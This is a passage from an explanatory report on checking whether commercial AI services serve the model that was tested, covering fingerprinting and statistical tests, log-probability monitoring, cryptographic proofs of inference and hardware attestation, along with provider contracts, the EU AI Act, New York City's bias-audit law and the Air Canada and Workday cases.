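- It depends on finding the sensitive words. A list or detector can miss indirect clues, such as a college or a neighbourhood that suggests race.
- Masking can remove information that the answer needs. In "the Jewish holiday begins at sundown", the placeholder hides which holiday is meant.
- Sometimes no token passes both thresholds. COFT then writes the likeliest token without any guarantee, which happened in fewer than 1% of steps.

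The loss of information is the most serious of these for medicine. A clinic would have to leave the attribute unmasked in cases where it is medically relevant, and someone would have to decide in advance which cases those are.

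## Whether the model that was tested is the model that answers

A test result describes the model that was tested, but users may later get answers from a different one. Providers update and retire models, and some resellers appear to advertise one model and serve another. In a 2026 audit of three unofficial resellers, 11 of the 24 services tested failed an identity check.

For under a dollar, users who can only send prompts can detect most outright swaps of an open-weight model, but they often miss compressed copies and occasional substitutions. Cryptographic proofs are much stricter. In November 2026 Anthropic released a prototype that can prove which weights produced an answer from a 400-billion-parameter model, but it takes more than 70 times the usual computation. Such a proof does not show whether the answer is correct or fair.

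### Changes behind the same name

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could cut costs without customers noticing. The provider could send some requests to a smaller model at busy times, store the weights with fewer digits (quantisation), change the model's hidden instructions, reduce its reasoning effort or reuse its answer to a similar earlier request. Innocent changes, such as new chips or a better safety filter, can also alter answers.

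In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how quickly a fairness audit goes out of date. Facchini had models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university, once in September 2025 and twice in autumn 2026. By then, providers had retired two of the original four models and withdrawn a third from the interface used for the audit. The fourth was still available under its old name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size.

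Every model in every round showed this preference, including the successors of the retired models, though its size varied. Users may therefore still be able to learn from an old audit what kind of bias to expect, but not how much. Only one model was available under the same name a year later, so the study cannot show how often such shifts happen. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and they missed their own deadline in both cases that Facchini could check. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model named in compliance documents may then not be the one customers use.

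Some reported changes in a model's behaviour come from comparing two known versions. One study found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the study openly compared two versions, although *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes the drop as happening without a version change. The study shows that an update can break a customer's software, but it isn't evidence that the provider hid the update.

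### Unofficial resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied services that resell access to leading models but don't document where the answers come from. It found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three popular ones, each offering eight models.

The test used fingerprinting, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven of the 24 services matched a different model from the one advertised. At two resellers, "GPT-5" answered most like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on services whose true model they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of the services that ran the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions.

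Four of the eleven mismatches do not look like cost-cutting, because the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one advertised. For example, one reseller's "GPT-5-mini" most resembled GPT-5. These cases could be errors in the fingerprinting, or the reseller may have stopped offering the cheaper model.

The worst loss of accuracy came from services that passed the identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of MedQA questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers, although the fingerprints matched Gemini 2.5 Flash every time. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause, but the resellers' near-identical scores suggest a shared one, such as a setting that cuts answers short.

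An accuracy test can also miss a substitution. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" resembled the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. The two models score 44.6% and 42.9% on a test of graduate-level science, which is too close to tell them apart, but 14.4% and 3.3% on competition mathematics.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turn the identity question into a standard statistical problem. The user collects answers from a trusted copy of the model and from the service, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution:

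1. Send 25 prompts to both, about ten times each, at a temperature of 1. Limit each answer to 50 tokens.
2. For any two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, let k(y, y′) be the number of positions at which they have the same token, or the same character if the service returns only text.
3. Average k over pairs from the trusted copy, pairs from the service, and pairs with one answer from each. Combine the averages into a distance, the maximum mean discrepancy:

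MMD = average k(copy, copy) + average k(service, service) − 2 × average k(copy, service)

4. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups, recompute the distance, and repeat many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, conclude that the models differ.

Suppose every answer is either "yes" or "no", and the trusted copy answers "yes" 90% of the time but the service only 70%. Two answers from the copy match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two from the service match with probability 0.58, and an answer from the copy matches one from the service with probability 0.66. The distance is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. If the service also answered "yes" 90% of the time, the distance would be zero.

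With ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantisation, 77.4% of the time. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of swaps between closely related ones, such as the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, and some differed more than a different model's answers would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, but the team did not share the results with any provider before publication.

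Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so a user can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. This comparison may reveal a change, but it cannot show that the provider served the advertised model in the first place.

### What the comparison misses

The test's main weakness is detecting compressed models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test detected a quantised copy of a smaller model less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. These results conflict with the much better ones above, possibly because the prompts or sample sizes differed. The paper also found that honest services can fail the test if they run the model on different software from the trusted copy. In Zhang and colleagues' trials with known models, the test missed 18.7% of substitutions.

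A provider can also substitute only some of the time. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of queries needed. Let ε be the share of requests that go to the substitute, q the chance that a substituted answer gives itself away, and δ the acceptable risk of missing the substitution. Then

queries needed = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

With δ at 5%, it takes about 100 queries to catch a service that diverts 10% of requests to a model recognisable in 30% of its answers. It takes about 6,000 if the service diverts 1% of requests to a compressed copy recognisable in 5% of its answers. The paper finds that some prompts expose compression much better than others, and that the best prompts vary between models.

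Repeating 25 prompts ten times also looks unlike normal use, so a dishonest provider could recognise the test and answer it with the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one answer to each prompt from the service. The user runs the same prompt many times on a trusted copy of the model and ranks the service's answer among the results. If the models are the same, all ranks should be equally common over many prompts. This test is probably harder to recognise, but the user still needs the weights.

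### Monitoring token probabilities

When a service returns token probabilities, a user can detect changes far more cheaply. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Rounding makes these vary a little between requests, so they average each token's value over a period and compare two periods:

S = average over tokens of |mean in first period − mean in second period|

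In tests on small open-weight models, this method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

The researchers monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per service per year. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the published weights do not change. Two providers declined to give details, and one of them said it makes changes regularly.

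They found no changes in OpenAI's 19 services. They monitored those services for a combined 6.9 years, so by the rule for zero failures the true rate could be as high as 0.43 changes per service per year. They also counted only large shifts, so smaller changes may have gone unrecorded at every provider.

The method cannot distinguish a change of model from a change of server software. It also needs token probabilities, which users can no longer get from the leading reasoning models. Only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned token probabilities.

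### Recomputing some of the answers

An auditor who holds the weights can rerun a request and compare the results. Random sampling normally makes the two answers differ even when the provider runs the correct model, but *DiFR* (2025) removes most of this variation by having the provider and the auditor use the same seed. The auditor can then predict nearly every token, and only occasional rounding differences remain.

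Recomputing an answer takes at most about as much computation as producing it, and the auditor doesn't need to check every answer. If a provider uses the wrong model for 5% of its answers, a random sample of 60 will include at least one of those answers 95% of the time. This works only if the provider doesn't know beforehand which answers the auditor will check.

The auditor needs the weights, the full prompt including any hidden instructions, and the seed. A customer of a closed model has only its own part of the prompt. The customer would have to trust an outside auditor whom the provider allows to see all three, and patients' messages would reach one more organisation.

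*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way for an auditor to check a model's calculation without seeing all the weights. The provider publishes a short code computed from every intermediate number in the calculation, which would no longer match if any of those numbers changed. The auditor then asks for the numbers along a random path through the network and confirms that they follow from one another. In tests, producing the code took 5.8 milliseconds and the check took 12 milliseconds, whereas an older system took 388 seconds to produce a full cryptographic proof for a 7-billion-parameter model. However, each check reveals some weights, and checking one path can miss tampering elsewhere in the network.

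### Secure hardware

Some chips can sign a statement about the software they are running, a process known as attestation:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes the matching public key.
2. When the provider loads the model, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software and, if the system includes them, of the weights.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint, and the user checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key.
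4. The user compares the fingerprint with that of the tested model and opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected part of the machine.

Attestation takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof because the chip runs the model normally and does not have to prove each calculation. According to noze's company blog post *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, attestation is already available on Nvidia's H100 chips.

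Users must still trust the chip manufacturer. Song notes that security depends on the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and on the chip not leaking secrets through signals such as timing. noze points out that Nvidia also excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its guarantee. This exclusion is a problem for users who distrust the provider, because the provider has physical access to the machine.

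### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust either an auditor or a chip manufacturer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model produced a particular response. In outline, such a system works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights.
2. It converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, because the rounding in ordinary arithmetic can change with the load on the server.
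3. It runs the model on the request and commits to the intermediate numbers.
4. Software derives random challenges from these commitments, so that the provider cannot choose them, and uses them to test whether every step follows from the one before.
5. The user's computer checks the resulting proof against the published commitment.

In a zero-knowledge proof, random masking also ensures that the user learns nothing about the weights.

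Checking is cheaper than recomputing because random challenges can test a large calculation all at once. Suppose the provider claims that multiplying tables of numbers A and B gives C. The checker picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their correct product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (2, 3), A(Br) and Cr both equal (104, 236). If the provider changes the 50 to 51, Cr becomes (104, 239) and the test fails. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, the test takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion to recompute the product. Real systems use more elaborate tests that do not require the checker to see the tables.

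FlashProve takes almost four minutes to produce proofs for a batch of 24 requests, an average of about nine seconds per request. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for the same 400-billion-parameter model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system for open-weight models. The table combines Solberg's figures with those in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

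| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters (about 17 billion active per token) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Tokens per proof | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Average time on one GPU | About 9 seconds | 92.5 seconds |
| Cost relative to running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
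| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| What the proof covers | By default, one token chosen without random sampling | The whole reply, including random sampling |

The overhead ratios are not directly comparable, because FlashProve's baseline is a fast commercial-style server and Sable's is its own whole-number version of the model. A Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. Each proof reveals a little information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

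The proof applies to the whole-number version of the model, which does not behave exactly like the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. For two newer Qwen models, scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics stayed within 1.7 points of the originals'. With FlashProve, the most likely token differs from the original's in 7% to 9% of positions. A clinic that wants proofs should therefore test the converted model rather than the original.

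FlashProve-Next, by the independent researcher Song, keeps the provider's ordinary arithmetic, allows for rounding, and proves only a random sample of the calculation. At the default setting, it aims to catch a provider that gets at least half of the calculation wrong. Each piece sampled from such a provider has at most a one-in-two chance of being correct, so the chance that 105 pieces all pass is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, the provider's chance of passing would be about 2⁻⁴¹, or one in two trillion.

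This would expose a provider that sends a whole request to a cheaper model, but a provider that falsifies 49% of the calculation can pass every time. Lowering the tolerance to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The method is also at an earlier stage than the other two. Its main timed proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and Song has not yet proved that this version keeps the weights secret.

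Users of any of these systems still rely on the checking software. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to prove FlashProve's main security properties, but according to Pogorelec, the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. A mistake in the program that produces proofs matters less to the customer, because a sound checker would reject a false proof, but such a mistake could still expose the provider's weights.

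### Linking a test score to the model in service

The same tools could link a test score to the model customers use, which is called verifiable evaluation. Constantin lists this among the uses that Anthropic foresees for FlashProve. The provider would first commit to its weights. An evaluator would then choose the questions, so that the provider could not train a special model for them. The provider would return a proof with each answer, and the evaluator would mark the answers and publish the score next to the commitment. A customer whose answers come with proofs against the same commitment would know that the score belongs to the model in use.

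At FlashProve's speed, proving 300 test answers would take about 47 minutes on one GPU, if each question and answer fits into 1,024 tokens. Checking them would take about 85 minutes. The résumé audit with 24,024 pairs of candidates would need about five days of GPU time for each model. FlashProve checks a single token by default, which is enough for a "yes" or "no" without written reasoning. The provider has to run the questions, so the evaluator cannot keep them secret and needs new ones for each new version of the model.

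Proving every answer in daily use would be too expensive for most customers. If the customer picks one answer in a hundred to be proved, after receiving them all, the average computing cost rises by roughly 70% to 95%. As with recomputation, 60 proofs would probably expose a provider that cheats on 5% of answers. But the provider would have to use the whole-number model for all its answers, because it might be unable to prove an answer from the ordinary version.

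The same weights can give different answers if, after the evaluation, the provider adds hidden prompts or changes how it samples tokens. Song's design therefore commits the provider to its hidden prompts and sampling rule as well as its weights.

A valid proof can accompany a wrong or biased answer. If the clinic's model tells a patient with chest tightness to stay at home, the proof confirms that the tested model gave that advice. Proofs would not have changed GPT-3.5-turbo's bias towards White-coded names in the hiring audit either.

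## What contracts and regulation promise users

OpenAI and Anthropic promise their business customers very little about the content of their models' answers. Under their standard terms, the customer must check that answers are accurate, and each company generally limits its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The most specific promises a customer can buy concern uptime and speed.

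Regulation goes further, but much of it is not yet in force or sets no minimum standard to pass. The EU's rules on accuracy, robustness and bias in high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. New York City already requires bias audits of some hiring tools, but an employer can keep using a tool that scores badly. In the courts, a Canadian airline had to pay for its chatbot's mistake, and a US software company is fighting a class action over its screening tools.

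### Standard business terms

In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI makes only one warranty about the product, that the service will match its documentation "in all material respects". It otherwise supplies the service "as is" and does not guarantee that answers will be accurate. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also disclaim accuracy. Customers must decide whether an answer suits their purpose and whether a person should review it, and must warn their own users to check factual statements.

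| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty that answers are accurate | None | None |
| Limit on liability | Payments in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities | Fees in the previous 12 months, except for indemnities |
| Claims by outsiders that the provider covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims by outsiders that the customer covers | Those related to its applications, its content or a breach of the agreement | Those related to its inputs or to prohibited uses |

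OpenAI has since updated its agreement, but the January 2026 version keeps the twelve-month limit, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a ConductAtlas page that tracks changes to the agreement.

Suppose the clinic pays a provider $1,000 a month, and a patient with chest tightness gets advice from the model to stay at home and then wins $500,000 from the clinic. The clinic could normally recover at most $12,000 from the provider. It would first have to show that the provider broke a promise, which is difficult if the provider made no promise about the answer.

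The last two rows of the table concern indemnities, in which one party promises to pay for claims that outsiders bring against the other. Both companies cover customers against claims that an answer infringes someone's copyright, and Google Cloud does much the same. These indemnities don't extend to discrimination or wrong medical advice. If a rejected applicant sued OpenAI over an employer's screening tool, the employer might have to pay OpenAI's costs, because OpenAI's customers agree to cover claims related to their own applications.

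Some terms also restrict the tasks users can give a model. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, state that the company's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Hospitals can buy a version called ChatGPT for Healthcare, but they must verify its information and must not rely primarily or solely on it when making decisions about a patient. A clinic that used only this product to decide who needs a visit would break those terms.

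### Uptime, speed and changes of model

A provider can keep all its promises about availability and speed while its model gives wrong answers. Under OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, large customers reserve capacity on one fixed version of a model for at least 30 days. OpenAI promises them 99.9% uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. For GPT-5.5, it also promises more than 50 tokens per second 99% of the time, at $750 a day for each 50,000 tokens per minute.

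Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models. According to the consultancy Redress Compliance, Microsoft gives customers a 10% credit on the affected service if monthly uptime falls below 99.9%, but nothing if the model's answers get worse or Microsoft retires the model.

Scale Tier provides one of the five parts of a usable guarantee because it fixes the model version. The clinic could test that version itself and expect the results to keep applying, provided it trusts OpenAI to keep serving that version.

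Under the ordinary agreement, OpenAI may update its services and must notify customers only if an update materially reduces functionality. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' notice if it does. An update that improved average accuracy but changed the advice for a tenth of patients might not count as a reduction. Even if the clinic received a notice, it would have only those five days to rerun several hundred test messages and have physicians mark them.

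### Insurance against wrong answers

A few insurers sell the protection against poor performance that providers leave out. The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover since 2018 for AI systems that miss an agreed level of performance. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay for losses when a system's performance falls far below its initial level, such as when a chatbot drops from 95% correct answers to 85%.

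Policies of this kind measure decline from a baseline, so they may not cover errors the system was already making when the policy began. The insurer and the customer also have to agree on a test set, a checker and a threshold. A customer that cannot specify these for its own task will find that task hard to insure.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk. They include analysing CVs and assessing loan applications, as Euronews (2025) notes, and the Act's list also covers emergency patient triage. Two of its articles deal directly with robustness and fairness:

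- Article 10 concerns data. The data used to train, validate and test a system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The company responsible must look for biases that could endanger health, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them.
- Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The company must state the level of accuracy, and how it measured it, in the instructions for use. If the system keeps learning after its release, the company must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The hiring game with invented ethnic groups shows how such a loop can arise.

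Neither article sets a number. For triage, an appropriate level could be 93% agreement with physicians or 99%, and the Act leaves such details largely to technical standards. An accuracy figure in the instructions would still improve on the standard contracts, because customers could compare it with their own test results.

These duties fall mainly on the provider, the Act's term for the company that puts the high-risk system on the market under its own name. This is often the maker of a screening tool rather than the company that runs the underlying language model. An employer that buys the tool has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative.

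An employer that builds its own screening tool on a general model takes on the duties of the tool's maker, although it has never seen the model's training data. The model's developer must document the model's capabilities and limits for those who build on it. This documentation helps, but it doesn't let the employer check the training data for bias.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

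| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered through EU product law, such as certain medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The clinic's tool could fall under either date, depending on whether it handles emergencies and whether it counts as a medical device.

Under a further exemption, a company that lawfully put a type of system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count as a significant change, since it can alter a large share of the answers, but the regulation does not mention this case.

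The same regulation makes one kind of fairness test easier. Companies that make or use AI systems may now process sensitive personal data, such as race or health, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. A clinic comparing miss rates between ethnic groups would have a good argument that it meets the first condition, because synthetic patients have no real outcomes. European Union law does not require most users to run such tests.

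### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law bars employers from using an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates in advance that it will use the tool.

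The audit calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

Impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

The four-fifths rule uses the same ratio, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with it, although the figure could help an applicant sue under other laws.

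For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a large gap among the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio between the groups' shares is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers and 80 of them are men, women are selected at a quarter of the men's rate.

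The audit doesn't cover age or disability, and doesn't test whether the tool's decisions are accurate or stay the same when a résumé is reworded. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, which can hide bias in individual jobs, as the Stanford study of 4 million applications showed.

The law does not specify who must pay for the audit. A vendor can commission one and share it with its customers, but each employer remains responsible for having a valid audit. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, apart from the audit fee. But the employer or the vendor normally chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to please its client.

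Few employers appear to publish anything. Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the institute Data & Society checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may have broken the law, but others may not use such tools or may have decided that their tools do not "substantially" assist a decision. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, which is a serious weakness in a law that relies on publicity.

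Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused to pay.

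Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. In February 2024 the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the website against another.

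The decision does not bind other courts. It does not establish whether the chatbot used a language model, but its reasoning would apply equally to one that did. An organisation that uses a model to answer customers is responsible for the answers, whoever runs the model. A warning such as the one Anthropic requires might help the organisation's defence, but Moffatt's case suggests that a customer may reasonably trust an answer on a company's own website.

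### The Workday litigation

In the Workday case, the company is one step further from the decision, because it sells software that employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued after being rejected for more than 100 jobs he had applied for through Workday's system. He alleges that the software disproportionately screens out certain groups. This is a claim of disparate impact, which under US law does not require proof that anyone intended to discriminate.

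Workday argued that the employers made the decisions, but in July 2024 a federal court in California allowed the main claims to proceed. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), the court held that Workday could plausibly be its customers' agent, because they had delegated part of their hiring authority to its software. The court added that treating software and human decision-makers differently "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era", as quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*.

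In 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* reports that she saw all the applicants as sharing the question of whether Workday's recommendation system has a disparate impact on people over forty. Workday later argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view.

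On 22 June 2026 the court rejected most of Workday's latest challenges, according to the law firm FMG Law. Gao and colleagues report that Workday must therefore face class-action claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and older workers. The law firm Duane Morris notes that this is not a final ruling on the merits, so the plaintiffs still have to prove that the software had the effect they allege.

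Even if the plaintiffs won, OpenAI or Anthropic would not necessarily be liable for a hiring tool built on their models. The agency argument depends on employers having handed over part of the hiring decision, and a company that sells general access to a model is further removed from that decision than Workday is. But a provider could not rely on its liability cap against the applicants, because the applicants never agreed to its terms.

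### What each side can control

Providers have a reasonable case for not guaranteeing answers. The customer writes the prompt, chooses the cases and decides what to do with the result, all of which can change how well the model performs. Karvonen and Marks showed that adding a company description to a hiring prompt can be enough to widen a model's racial gap, so no provider could promise a small gap for every prompt an employer might write. The European Union accepts part of this argument. It extended the permission to process sensitive data partly because users can also cause bias.

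Users and regulators reply that only the provider knows what data it used for training, when it changes the model and which hidden instructions it adds. A clinic can test the answers it receives, but it cannot examine the training data for bias or prevent an update. Contracts that make customers solely responsible for accuracy therefore give them a duty they can only partly fulfil.

Both arguments are sound, but neither justifies leaving the whole risk with one side. A provider could reasonably warrant a test result for a fixed version of its model, with stated prompts and settings, and promise customers enough notice of changes to repeat their own tests. The customer would still be responsible for its own prompts and for checking that the result holds for its patients or applicants. Scale Tier shows that a provider can already commit to a fixed version. A warranty on accuracy would also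 require the provider to pay when the model misses the stated result. The standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic include no such requirement.
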